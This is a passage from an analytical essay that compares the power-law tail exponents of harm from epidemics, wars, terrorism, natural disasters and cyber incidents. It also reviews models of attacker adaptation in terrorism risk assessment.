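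Cirillo and Taleb cap the death toll of an epidemic at the world's population, which makes the mean finite. They estimate that epidemics above the threshold kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record. Their estimate is higher because the record is unlikely to include events near the cap.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same list and disputed the power law. Corral started the tail at about 33,000 deaths and estimated an exponent of a = 0.34 from 43 epidemics. A lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics well, and simulated lognormal data looked the same as the real data in the checks Cirillo and Taleb used. Under a lognormal, the fitted exponent should rise with the starting point, as it does between the two papers. Above 364,000 deaths, where only 21 epidemics remain, the lognormal fitted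 no better than a power law.

Corral also doubts that the list is complete, because the only epidemic it contains between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death. When he kept only the years from 1485 to 2000, where the record is more even, his estimate of a was still about 0.33. The dispute affects whether the mean is infinite, but either way epidemics have a heavier tail than terrorism. The Black Death accounts for about 39 percent of all deaths on the list, while the attack on New York accounts for about 7 percent of deaths in the terrorism database.

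### What counts as one event

Becerra and colleagues found that wars have lighter tails than disasters, whereas Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found that the two are much alike, with a = 0.63 for wars between 1816 and 2007. The results probably differ because the two studies counted different things. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, distinguish deaths in single events within a war, such as a bombing or a clash, from total deaths in a war. Single events have a density exponent of around 2.5, so a is about 1.5, while whole wars have exponents of 1.5 to 1.7, so a is between 0.5 and 0.7.

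A simulation of 1,000 wars tested whether adding up events could account for the difference. Each war had its own density exponent, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its own number of events, drawn from a lognormal distribution. The deaths in each war were added up, and a power law was fitted to samples of 100 totals. The fitted exponents fell mostly in the range that historians' records give for whole wars. The largest totals came from wars that had both many events and an unusually high share of deadly ones. In such a simulation, about one war in six has a density exponent below 2, and those wars dominate the tail.

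This makes the comparison with terrorism lopsided. An earthquake that destroys buildings in thirty towns counts once in a disaster database, while a bombing campaign in thirty towns counts thirty times. If an adversary's harm is counted by campaign, whole wars are the better comparison, and their exponent is about the same as that of earthquakes and storms. Wars therefore have a heavier tail than single attacks, but not a heavier one than these natural hazards. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) uses another unit, the total number of terrorism deaths worldwide on each day from 1968 to 2009, which combines the three entries for 11 September into one.

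Recent estimates for particular conflicts also use single events. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (2023) reports a density exponent near 2.5 for the conflict in Colombia. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) reports values that imply a is between about 1.0 and 1.5 for violence in Israel and Palestine. It also cites a survey of conflicts and terrorism worldwide in which a ranged from 0.37 to 4.21, so a single worldwide figure can be very inaccurate for a given conflict. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, find that a was mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 from 2023 to 2025.

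The estimates for Yemen and Syria deserve some caution. They come from ACLED, a database of conflict events which, according to Spagat and colleagues, recorded 10 deaths whenever the true number was unknown. This produced a large artificial spike at 10 deaths in its data for Yemen from 2015 to 2019. Abdou and Johnson acknowledge that the data are poor, and fit only the power law, without testing whether another distribution would fit better.

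Some databases also mix single events with totals. The Iraq Body Count, for example, has entries that each count all the bodies that reached the Baghdad morgue in a month. In another database, 36 percent of the entries for the war in Angola combined several events. When Spagat and colleagues removed those entries, the p-value for a power law rose from 0.14 to 0.81, where a higher value means a better fit.

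The table gives all the main estimates as values of a.

| Hazard | Harm counted | Period | a | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, worldwide | Deaths per attack | 1968–2006 | 1.38 | Clauset and colleagues |
| International terrorism | Deaths per attack | 1968–2007 | 0.93 | Clauset and Woodard |
| Events within wars | Deaths per event | Various wars | About 1.5 | Spagat and colleagues |
| Yemen and Syria | Deaths per event | 2023–2025 | Mostly 1.5–2.5 | Abdou and Johnson |
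| Whole wars | Deaths per war | 1816–2007 | 0.63 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Earthquakes, worldwide | Deaths per disaster | 1900–2013 | 0.51 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Storms, worldwide | Deaths per disaster | 1900–2013 | 0.65 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| US earthquakes and hurricanes | Deaths per disaster | 20th century | 0.4–0.6 | Nishenko and Barton |
| US floods and tornadoes | Deaths per disaster | 20th century | 1.3–1.4 | Nishenko and Barton |
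| Earthquake losses | Money | Not stated | 0.6–1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Wind catastrophes | Money | Not stated | About 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Wildfires in Alberta | Firefighting costs | Not stated | About 0.85 | Chen and Wang |
| Epidemics above 200,000 deaths | Deaths per epidemic | 429 BC–2020 | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Epidemics above 33,000 deaths | Deaths per epidemic | 429 BC–2020 | 0.34 | Corral |

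### Other differences between the records

The fits in the table start at 12 deaths for terrorism and 1,000 for earthquakes worldwide. If the true distributions are closer to lognormal, starting lower gives terrorism a smaller fitted exponent. In Clauset and Woodard's resamples, the average a was 1.21 instead of 1.4 when the tail started at 4 or 5 deaths. Using the same starting size for both hazards would therefore tend to widen the gap between their exponents.

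Databases also miss small events. The earthquake catalogues that Nishenko and Barton used included only earthquakes with ten or more deaths, and their flood records itemized only major floods. These omissions make the curve too flat at the low end, so an analyst who includes that end in the fit gets an exponent that is too small.

The number of people exposed to an event limits how many it can kill. After Nishenko and Barton adjusted for population, earthquake deaths in most of the eight countries they studied followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot. In Iran and Turkey, deaths stopped following the line somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000. They suggest that poor construction had already raised losses there to the maximum. In one Iranian village, an earthquake in 1968 destroyed every building and killed 74 percent of the inhabitants. A single terrorist attack reaches its limit at a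 much lower death toll because it can kill only people within reach of one target, which may partly explain why terrorism has a steeper tail.

Deaths and monetary costs need not follow the same distribution either. An earthquake in a rich city may destroy a lot of property but kill few people. The Alberta figure measures what the authorities spent on firefighting, so it depends on their response as well as on the fires.

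As protection changes over time, a country can become safer even while its tail exponent falls, which makes the tail look heavier. In Italy, the exponent a for earthquake deaths fell from about 0.4 in the nineteenth century to about 0.26 in the twentieth because there were fewer small disasters. The rate of the worst earthquakes was essentially the same in both centuries. Effective policing against small terrorist attacks could also lower the exponent for terrorism.

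The terrorism record also includes only attacks that happened, so, as Clauset and Woodard note, their probabilities are conditional on past efforts to prevent attacks. If police stopped large plots more often than small ones, the plots would have a heavier tail than the attacks. Clauset and colleagues caution against treating terrorism like a natural disaster, because policies aimed at its political causes might change the pattern altogether. This is the third meaning of the claim, about adaptation, which cannot be tested with exponents from past attacks.

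A more basic difficulty is that earthquakes and terrorists differ in much more than whether they look for weak points. Earthquake energy follows a power law regardless of what the earthquake hits, while a terrorist has to obtain his explosives. Looking for weak points might give terrorism a much heavier tail than striking at random would, yet still a lighter one than earthquakes have. Measuring the effect of the search would require comparing attacks with accidents that involve similar means and targets. So the table is evidence against the general claim that adversaries cause heavier-tailed harm than natural hazards, but it doesn't show how searching for weak points affects the tail for a given adversary.

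### Plans that grow until someone stops them

If terrorism does have a power-law tail, city sizes probably don't explain it. The populations of large American cities follow a power law with an exponent of 1.36, almost exactly the exponent for deaths in terrorist attacks, and this could produce the tail if terrorists struck cities at random and killed in proportion to population, without searching for deadlier targets. But Clauset and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.2 between a city's population and the deaths in attacks there.

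They also could not predict the size of attacks from the features of countries. They took a published statistical model of how often countries suffer terrorism, based on factors such as income and constraints on government, and applied it to deaths per attack. The model never predicted ten or more deaths in an attack. Whatever draws terrorists to a country seems to have little to do with how many people they kill there.

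Their own explanation is that a plot becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, but each further step gives the authorities another chance to stop it. Let the harm a plot could do grow at rate g, so that after preparation time t it is e^(gt) times that of the smallest attack. Let the share of attacks with more than t of preparation behind them fall as e^(−st), where s is the rate at which arrests, second thoughts or early strikes end preparation. An attack does harm above x only if its preparation lasted longer than ln(x)/g. The share of attacks for which this is true is

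e^(−s·ln(x)/g) = x^(−s/g).

This is a power law with a = s/g, the rate of stopping divided by the rate of growth. Neither exponential alone would give a power law. If the potential harm doubles every month and half of all plots end each month, a is 1. For a to match terrorism's exponent of 1.38, about 62 percent of plots must end each month, and if 75 percent end, a is 2. Fairly small changes in policing could therefore change the tail a great deal.

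Clauset and colleagues expect states and terrorists to be about equally capable, with states having a slight advantage because they last longer. That would make *a* slightly greater than 1, which is roughly right. Their direct evidence is two cases. Planning for the 11 September attacks seems to have begun in 1996. The men who tried to bomb London on 21 July 2005 apparently started planning only after the 7 July bombings, and none of their main charges exploded. Clauset and colleagues call their model a toy, and nobody has measured either rate well enough to predict *a*.

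The model does not require plotters to search for weak points. The tail would be the same whether they spent their time on reconnaissance or on collecting explosives. The sizes of forest fires would also follow a power law with a = s/g if each fire doubled in area every hour and had a constant chance of being put out by rain. The state's intelligence matters most in the model, because better detection raises s and makes the tail lighter.

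Search could still lower the exponent a, but only if b, the tail exponent of search effort, is below 1, as the previous section showed. If the number of targets a plot has examined grows exponentially at rate r, and the authorities and the plotters' own mistakes end plots at rate s, then b = s/r. Search therefore lowers a only if r is greater than s. A team that scouts a fixed number of targets each month does not meet this condition.

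### Groups that merge and scatter

The other main explanation concerns the size of armed groups. In 2005 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed a model in which groups of fighters merge when they meet and occasionally scatter into individuals, for instance when they sense danger. Abdou and Johnson give the equations. In its simplest version, a group's chance of merging or scattering is proportional to its size, and merging is much more common than scattering.

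Let m_s be the share of all fighters who belong to groups of size s. In a steady state, mergers must create groups of each size as fast as they absorb them into larger ones. If scattering is rare, this means that for every size above 1

m_s = ½ × (the sum of m_i × m_j over all pairs with i + j = s).

About half the fighters are then on their own, an eighth are in pairs, a sixteenth are in groups of three, and so on. For large groups, the share of fighters in groups of size s falls as s^(−3/2). Each of these groups contains s fighters, so the number of groups falls as s^(−5/2). This is a density exponent of 2.5, or a = 1.5, for group size.

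The model assumes that the number of people killed in an attack is proportional to the size of the group, and that groups of every size attack equally often. Deaths per attack then also have a = 1.5, near the figures for terrorism and for events within wars. But if a group twice as large attacked twice as often, a would be 0.5, the same as for earthquakes. Abdou and Johnson justify equal rates by suggesting that every fighter needs about the same time to recover and re-equip, regardless of group size.

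According to Schneier's *The Power Law of Terrorism* (2010), Aaron Clauset and Frederik Wiegel built a similar model for terrorist groups with a nearly unlimited supply of recruits, and it almost exactly reproduced the worldwide distribution. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the exponents for all such conflicts were converging on 2.5. Clauset and colleagues thought this unwarranted because the exponent varied so much with weapons and countries.

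The model has since become more flexible. In the version that Abdou and Johnson use, a can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, depending on how well large groups hold together compared with small ones. Most of the estimates in the table for terrorism and war fall within that range, so their agreement with the model is weak evidence for it. Spagat and colleagues say that their theory requires neither an exact power law nor an exponent of 2.5. A better test would measure group sizes directly and see whether they predict deaths. Abdou and Johnson suggest also testing whether the exponent dips before the largest battles, as it should if fighters are gathering into larger groups. It seemed to do so in Yemen and Syria, but they consider this tentative because of the quality of the data.

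In this model, the harm fighters do depends only on how many of them are together. They respond to the enemy by scattering when they sense danger, but they don't look for weak points. Johnson and his co-author compare the mathematics to that of chemical reactions, and molecules that stuck together and broke apart by the same rules would have the same distribution of cluster sizes.

In the model, b is 1.5 if a group's search effort is proportional to its membership. That is too high for the choice of targets to lower the exponent, which would require search effort to be much more unequal than the sizes of the groups.

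## Cyberattacks compared with accidents in the same systems

A hospital can lose control of its patients' records because a hacker breaks into the database or because an employee publishes it by mistake. In both cases the size of the database limits the harm. Hackers and careless employees act on the same systems, unlike terrorists and earthquakes, so comparing them is a fairer test of how searching for weak points affects the tail. If searching lowers the tail exponent, a, hacks should have a smaller exponent than accidents.

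The test still has flaws. Many accidents involve a lost laptop, which may hold far less data than a server. Hacks also often start with someone's mistake. A database that an employee left open counts as an accidental disclosure if nobody exploits it, but as a hack if a thief finds it first. The mistakes that expose the most valuable data may therefore end up counted as hacks. Accidentally disclosed records may also do less harm, because criminals may never read them.

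### Stolen and leaked records

In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette analysed 1,713 breaches at American organisations between January 2005 and September 2017. Each breach exposed more than 10,000 records, such as card numbers, passwords or medical files. Hacks by outsiders exposed 7.9 billion records, accidental disclosures 1.8 billion, lost or stolen devices 0.25 billion, and dishonest insiders less than 0.1 billion.

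A few large web companies dominate these totals, accounting for 5.7 billion of the hacked records and about 1.5 billion of those disclosed by accident. The largest hack exposed 3 billion records. In government, lost and stolen devices exposed about twice as many records as hacks did.

Totals depend on the number of breaches as well as their sizes, so they can't show which tail is heavier. Wheatley and colleagues therefore fitted a power law to successive groups of 50 hacks above 25,000 records. The exponent a fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. At a = 0.65, a hack ten times larger is 4.5 times rarer, while at 0.35 it is only 2.2 times rarer. With 50 events, the 95 percent margin is about ±0.2 for the earlier exponent and ±0.1 for the later one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Other kinds of breach were less extreme, and their sizes changed little over time.

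Hacks also became more frequent, especially large ones. The number involving more than 10,000 records grew by 8 percent a year, and the number involving more than a million grew by 19 percent. Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to supporting the claim that adversaries cause heavier-tailed harm than passive hazards.

The power law is doubtful, however. For hacks since 2014, a power law with an upper limit of 3 billion records fitted significantly better than one without a limit, and a lognormal distribution fitted about as well as the limited power law. An upper limit makes sense because nobody can steal more records than the largest database holds.

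Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found that neither malicious nor negligent data breaches had become larger or more frequent. They counted theft by insiders as malicious, and lost and stolen devices as negligent. Their data covered 2,253 breaches from 2005 to September 2015, collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), an American non-profit that also supplied much of the data for the 2019 study. A lognormal distribution described the sizes of the malicious breaches, and a skewed version of it, with more weight on large sizes, described those of the negligent ones.

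The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The later one covers two more years and looks only at the larger breaches. Edwards and colleagues let the centre of the distribution move over time but kept its spread fixed, so their main model could have missed a change confined to the tail. But they also checked breaches above 500,000 records separately and found no trend there either. They suggest that attackers and defenders may have improved at about the same rate, which would keep breach sizes steady even in an arms race.

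Breach counts also complicate the comparison between attacks and accidents. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, about eight times the 383 exposed by the median negligent one. But 12 percent of malicious breaches (93 of 781) and 9 percent of negligent ones (121 of 1,412) exceeded 500,000 records. The gap nearly disappears among the largest breaches, where it should be clearest if attackers picked the most damaging of several databases. This may be partly because the negligent group includes many lost devices and paper files, which lower its median.

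### Growing databases and larger firms

Even if the exponent for hacks did fall, hackers may not be responsible. Companies store far more data than they did in 2005, and if breach sizes are lognormal, this alone can lower the fitted exponent. For example, under the distribution that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches, fitting a power law to everything above 25,000 records gives an exponent of about 0.50. If every database became ten times larger and nothing else changed, the same method would give 0.37. The tail would appear heavier because the 25,000-record threshold would be closer to the middle of the distribution.

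Uneven growth would have a stronger effect. If a few cloud services and social networks grow much faster than the rest, database sizes become more unequal, and so do breach sizes, whether or not anyone looks for weak points.

If growing databases were the explanation, accidental disclosures should also have become larger, but Wheatley and colleagues saw no such trend. The effect may have taken longer to appear in accidents, since a later study, discussed below, finds that their tail grew heavier after 2016.

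Firm size is a harder problem. In earlier work, Wheatley and co-authors found that larger organisations face more attacks and suffer larger extreme breaches, but the 2019 analysis doesn't adjust for size. Whether to adjust depends on why hackers attack large firms. An analyst should adjust if large firms are attacked more only because they have more computers and staff exposed to the internet. But if hackers choose large firms for the amount of data they hold, that choice is part of the search the comparison is meant to measure, and adjusting for size would remove the effect. A breach database doesn't record why the hacker chose the victim. Size also isn't always a good guide to how much a victim can lose. In a preliminary check of American universities, Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between enrolment and the size of a breach.

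### From records to money

Insurers care about the cost of a breach, which can have a different tail exponent from the number of records. Suppose the chance that a breach exceeds n records is proportional to n^(−a), and cost grows as the number of records to the power p. Cost then exceeds c when the number of records exceeds a multiple of c^(1/p). This has a probability proportional to c^(−a/p), so the exponent for cost is a/p. When p is below 1, doubling the number of records less than doubles the cost, and a/p is greater than a, so the tail is lighter in money than in records.

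Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of p. Romanosky (2016) found about 0.3 in a commercial database that includes very large breaches, and Jacobs (2014) found 0.76 using breaches of up to about 100,000 records. If the tail exponent a is 0.35 for records, as in the recent hacks, the exponent for money (a/p) is 1.17 with Romanosky's estimate and 0.46 with Jacobs's. The same set of breaches therefore has a finite mean cost under the first estimate and an infinite one under the second.

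Other figures from Wheatley and colleagues suggest a value of p between these two, although the lower one may seem better suited to the tail because it comes from data that include large breaches. They assume that a moderate breach exposes 10,000 records at about $150 per record, and cite a survey in which breaches of 50 million records cost about $7 per record. Together these figures imply a p of about 0.64 and an exponent of 0.55 for money. Costs also vary about fivefold among breaches of the same size, which makes p hard to estimate, but this variation would not change the exponent if it were the same at every size.

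The predicted cost of breaches depends heavily on the cost model. Edwards and colleagues used their forecast of breaches to predict the total cost over the next three years. The upper end of the range was $179 billion at a flat rate of $201 per record and $19.9 billion with Jacobs's model.

If p is the same for attacks and accidents, changing the unit can't change which has the heavier tail. But p may differ, because a thief who steals a million card numbers can use only some of them before the banks cancel the rest, while the cost of an accidental disclosure may be mainly lawyers, fines and letters to customers. Comparing the two in money therefore requires separate cost data for each.

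### Attacks and accidents in three databases

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) make that comparison in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, using three databases. Advisen is a commercial collection of cyber incidents, mostly American. SAS OpRisk covers publicly reported business losses of all kinds above $100,000, from which the researchers extracted the cyber events. The third is the PRC's list of breaches, extended to 2019. Malicious events include attacks by outsiders and theft by employees, while negligent ones include system errors and unintentional disclosures.

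They estimated each exponent by ranking the largest events and fitting a line to the logarithms of rank and size. The table gives their preferred values of a, with 95 percent intervals.

| Database | Harm measured | Malicious | Negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen | Money | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| SAS, cyber events | Money | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| SAS, other business losses | Money | 1.05 (0.79–1.30) | 1.11 (0.95–1.28) |
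| Advisen | Accounts affected | 0.82 (0.70–0.95) | 0.74 (0.35–1.14) |
| PRC | Records | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |

Malicious events have the heavier tail in three rows and negligent events in two, and the intervals overlap in every row. The PRC comparison uses the most events, and its difference of 0.07 in the exponent would be borderline significant by itself. But a second method of choosing where the tail begins reverses the order, with exponents of 0.48 for malicious breaches and 0.44 for negligent ones. These data are not good evidence that attacks have a heavier tail than accidents in the same systems.

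They don't show that the exponents are equal, either. The tail used for Advisen's monetary losses contains only 34 negligent events, so even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed. Advisen has a known financial loss for fewer than 5 percent of malicious events and only 2 percent of negligent ones. Eling and colleagues checked for selective reporting by comparing breaches before and after American states required companies to disclose them. They found no clear change, but this test covers only breaches of personal data.

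The exponents for money are mostly higher than those for records or accounts, as the change of unit would suggest. The exception is negligent events in Advisen, where the exponent is 0.64 for money and 0.74 for accounts affected, but both estimates are very uncertain. The exponents for money lie within the range for the cost of earthquakes. Most are close to 1, so it is uncertain whether the mean loss is finite.

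Eling and colleagues found different trends from the 2019 study. The tail of monetary losses from malicious events became slightly lighter over time, while the trend in stolen records differed between databases. For negligent events, the tail for records became clearly heavier after 2016. (Their introduction reverses these trends, describing heavier tails for malicious events, but their detailed results don't support that.) They suggest that an attacker usually goes after a specific set of data, while an internal error can affect everything in a system. If that is right, having a target can make an attack smaller than an accident.

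Malicious events also don't have consistently higher average losses than negligent ones. In Advisen, the mean loss is $17.8 million for malicious events and $15.2 million for negligent events. In SAS, negligent events cost more, with a mean of $57.2 million against $27.2 million and a median of $2.7 million against $1.2 million. With exponents this close to 1, a few extreme events can change a mean a great deal, but the difference in medians is harder to dismiss. It may exist because criminals seek profit rather than the greatest harm.

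The clearest difference is in the number of events, with 53,317 malicious incidents and 17,845 negligent ones in the Advisen database. After correcting for events that enter the database late, Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown roughly exponentially for two decades. If the two kinds of event have similar tail exponents and typical losses, the larger number of attacks supports the weaker claim that adversaries make harm of every size more frequent.

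### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

The exponents above come mostly from events at single organisations. Insurers worry more about common-mode failures, in which one cause damages thousands of organisations at once. One of the largest recent examples was an accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world.

Tom Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years, each with an economic loss of at least $800 million. Four occurred between 2020 and 2024. Three were attacks on the medical payments company Change Healthcare, the car-dealership software company CDK Global, and users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The fourth, CrowdStrike's update, cost the most, at $1.7 billion.

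The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 did more damage than the CrowdStrike failure. NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies across the world. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* (2018) that the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. By that estimate and Johansmeyer's figure for CrowdStrike, NotPetya cost about six times as much. But the insurance company Parametrix put CrowdStrike's direct cost to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. By that estimate NotPetya cost only about twice as much, and including smaller companies would narrow the gap further.

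NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both reached computers through software updates, since NotPetya's attackers had hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. The main difference was that CrowdStrike's fault stopped machines from starting but left their data intact, while NotPetya was designed to destroy data and spread to other machines on the same network. An attacker can choose a weak point that an accident might also hit and add a more harmful payload. This would make attacks costlier than similar accidents, but if it multiplied every loss by about the same factor, the tail exponent would not change.

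Victims also limited the damage. As word of NotPetya spread, companies that it had not yet reached switched off their computers to avoid infection.

Johansmeyer's history gives little sign that the worst events are growing. About 82 percent of the total loss occurred between 1998 and 2004, although attacks have become much more common since. But 24 events are too few to estimate separate tail exponents for attacks and accidents.

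### Smaller events as a guide to larger ones

There are few cyber catastrophes to study, so Henderson, Solomko and colleagues looked at smaller events that also hit several organisations at once (*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, 2026). They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a shared cause, and found over 150 events linked to more than 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the model's labels by hand and found four mistakes.

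Insurance claims don't measure the full economic loss, because policies have deductibles and limits, so Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims, with a weight to correct for differences in the number of claims each year. The density exponent was 1.74, so a = 0.74, and events with ten times as many victims are about 5.5 times rarer. (Equation 5 in the paper has the exponent misprinted as −1.74, which would make such events 55 times rarer, but the result printed beside it is correct.) A power law was plausible, but a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff fitted at least as well. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

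They then drew 10,000 resamples of the events, fitted a power law to each, and extended it to sizes larger than any observed. The average wait for an event 100 times larger than MOVEit, the largest of the period by number of victims, was about 206 years. The standard deviation across the resamples was 621 years, so this figure is very uncertain. It may also overstate how rare such an event is, because averaging waiting times gives the most weight to the resamples in which large events are rarest. The average yearly chance must therefore be higher than one in 206. Combining the best-fitting exponent with their estimate of 4.2 years between events the size of MOVEit gives a wait of about 127 years.

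Converting the number of victims into money adds another uncertainty, because cost may not rise in proportion to victims. The CDK Global event ranked seventh by number of victims but cost more than the events ranked fourth to sixth. Henderson and colleagues value the largest event at $2 billion and assume that an event with 100 times as many victims would cost $200 billion. If cost rose as the number of victims to the power 0.8, that event would cost about $80 billion.

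The model also fits the earlier history badly. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, Johansmeyer's list has nine losses of that size between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then cost ten times as much as CrowdStrike's failure. That makes the prediction more reasonable for recent years, but it also means the rate of very large events can change a lot within a few decades, which is a problem for a forecast over two centuries.

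Even a $200 billion loss would not exceed the losses from the worst natural disasters. Over the past 20 years, five natural disasters have each cost more than $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, and two of them cost more than $200 billion.

Henderson and colleagues pool attacks with accidents, so their exponent can't show which has the heavier tail. Estimating a separate exponent for each would be a useful but imprecise test. Even if all 150 events were in the tail and half of them were accidents, each exponent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.17.

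None of these records includes a successful attack meant to cripple a whole economy, so analysts estimate the cost of one from hypothetical scenarios. According to Henderson and colleagues, earlier scenario studies put the damage at 0.2 to 2 percent of gross domestic product, while a later study used a single method for six extreme scenarios and estimated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

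## Calculating risk when the attacker responds to the defence

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, and they usually do it with probabilistic risk assessment. The analyst starts with something that could go wrong, such as a pump failure, and draws a tree of what might follow. Each branch gets a probability that depends on the branches before it, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the chance of the outcome at its end. If a pump fails once in ten years, its backup fails to start one time in a hundred, and the damage would then cost $50 million, that path adds $50,000 a year to the expected loss. NASA's assessment of the Space Shuttle had 5,000 trees, with 2 million branches, according to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010).

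Analysts commonly estimate the risk of terrorism by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm a successful attack would do. Suppose that each year a terrorist has an 8 percent chance of attacking a city's north station and a 2 percent chance of attacking its south station. Half of such attacks succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people, so the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. Guards at the north station would cut the success rate there to 10 percent. This would lower the expected toll to 18 if the attack probabilities stayed the same, but it would still be 50 if the terrorist saw the guards and always attacked the south station instead.

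The formula can also understate the guards' value. If the terrorist gives up whenever he would have gone north, the expected toll falls to 10. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) says that ignoring an attacker's ability to switch targets overstates the value of a defence, while ignoring deterrence understates it. It concludes that the three factors cannot simply be multiplied, because an attacker prefers targets where success is likely and the harm would be great.

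### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree for its first bioterrorism assessment, in 2006. The tree covered 28 biological agents, and experts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices.

*Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by the US National Research Council, advised DHS not to base decisions on its assessment until the faults were corrected. Some were ordinary mistakes, such as miscalculating the expected number of attacks. The main objection was to the method. Terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans, so the probability that they choose a given course "should be an output of analysis, not an input". *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) brought the same criticism to a wider audience.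 Two of the co-authors, Gerald Brown and David Banks, have also worked on alternative methods.

DHS thought the criticism came very close to rejecting probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism altogether. It polled leading risk analysts and commissioned a technical note from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who later published a fuller defence with three co-authors.

Ezell and colleagues argue that a probability is always a degree of belief, so an analyst can assign one to a terrorist's choice as well as to a pump failure. They also think numbers are clearer than the words intelligence agencies use. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was among those responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent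 asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

To account for adaptation, Ezell and colleagues propose starting from current defences and reassessing the probabilities whenever the defences change. They would show officials the old and new estimates side by side, because it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans in response. This uncertainty is a fair objection to models that assume the attacker sees everything.

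Reassessment solves the problem of the two stations, because an analyst who expects the terrorist to notice the guards can raise the south station's probability to 10 percent. But he needs that number before the city decides where to put the guards, and a separate one for every other plan the city is considering. A panel of experts could estimate these numbers for two stations, but for hundreds of possible plans the analyst needs a rule that predicts the attacker's choice from the defence, which is what the National Research Council had asked for.

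Brown and Cox add that the defender's probabilities can mislead even when the attacker never sees them. In their example, a terrorist can attack one of two ports. Everyone agrees that an attack would have a 30 percent chance of success at port A and a 60 percent chance at port B, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The terrorist only wants an attack to succeed, so on these figures he will choose port B, and a conventional analysis would put all the protection there.

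But the attacker may do some research first. If he can find out whether an attack on port B would work, he will attack it 60 percent of the time and otherwise try port A. The table gives the expected deaths in this and two other cases, using Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, he chooses port A if he learns that both attacks would work.

| What the terrorist can find out | Protect port B heavily | Protect both lightly |
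|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his mind | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting port B is the right choice only in the first case. A defender who does not know which case applies can protect both ports lightly, which keeps expected deaths at or below 144,000 in every case. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimization, which minimizes the worst expected loss across all the probabilities the attacker might plausibly act on.

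They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the terrorist can research both ports, because he sometimes learns that neither attack would work and calls it off. Full research does make an attack less likely, but it raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 72 percent. Without any research he always attacks and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while with full research he attacks 72 percent of the time and always succeeds.

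### Letting the attacker choose

An attacker-defender model is a game in which the defender allocates protection and the attacker then picks the best remaining option. Some versions let the defender respond again after the attack. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, for example, describes how to spend a limited biodefence budget to minimise the expected damage from the worst attack still available to a terrorist.

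Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) built a model of this kind for bioterrorism in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. They found that treating the attacker's choices as chance events instead of decisions can change which risks rank highest and may underestimate the risk. The underestimate arises because fixed probabilities average over the attacker's options, and an average is never larger than the largest option. The ranking can change because an attack that experts consider unlikely gets little weight in the average, yet may be the one a well-informed attacker would choose.

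The best defence can change when an attacker responds to it. Suppose three sites would lose 100, 60 and 20 if struck, and the defender has one unit of protection to divide among them. Each site's loss falls by the fraction of the unit it receives. If a storm is equally likely to strike each site, the defender should protect the first one fully, which leaves an expected loss of (0 + 60 + 20)/3, or about 26.7. But an attacker who sees this defence will strike the second site and cause a loss of 60.

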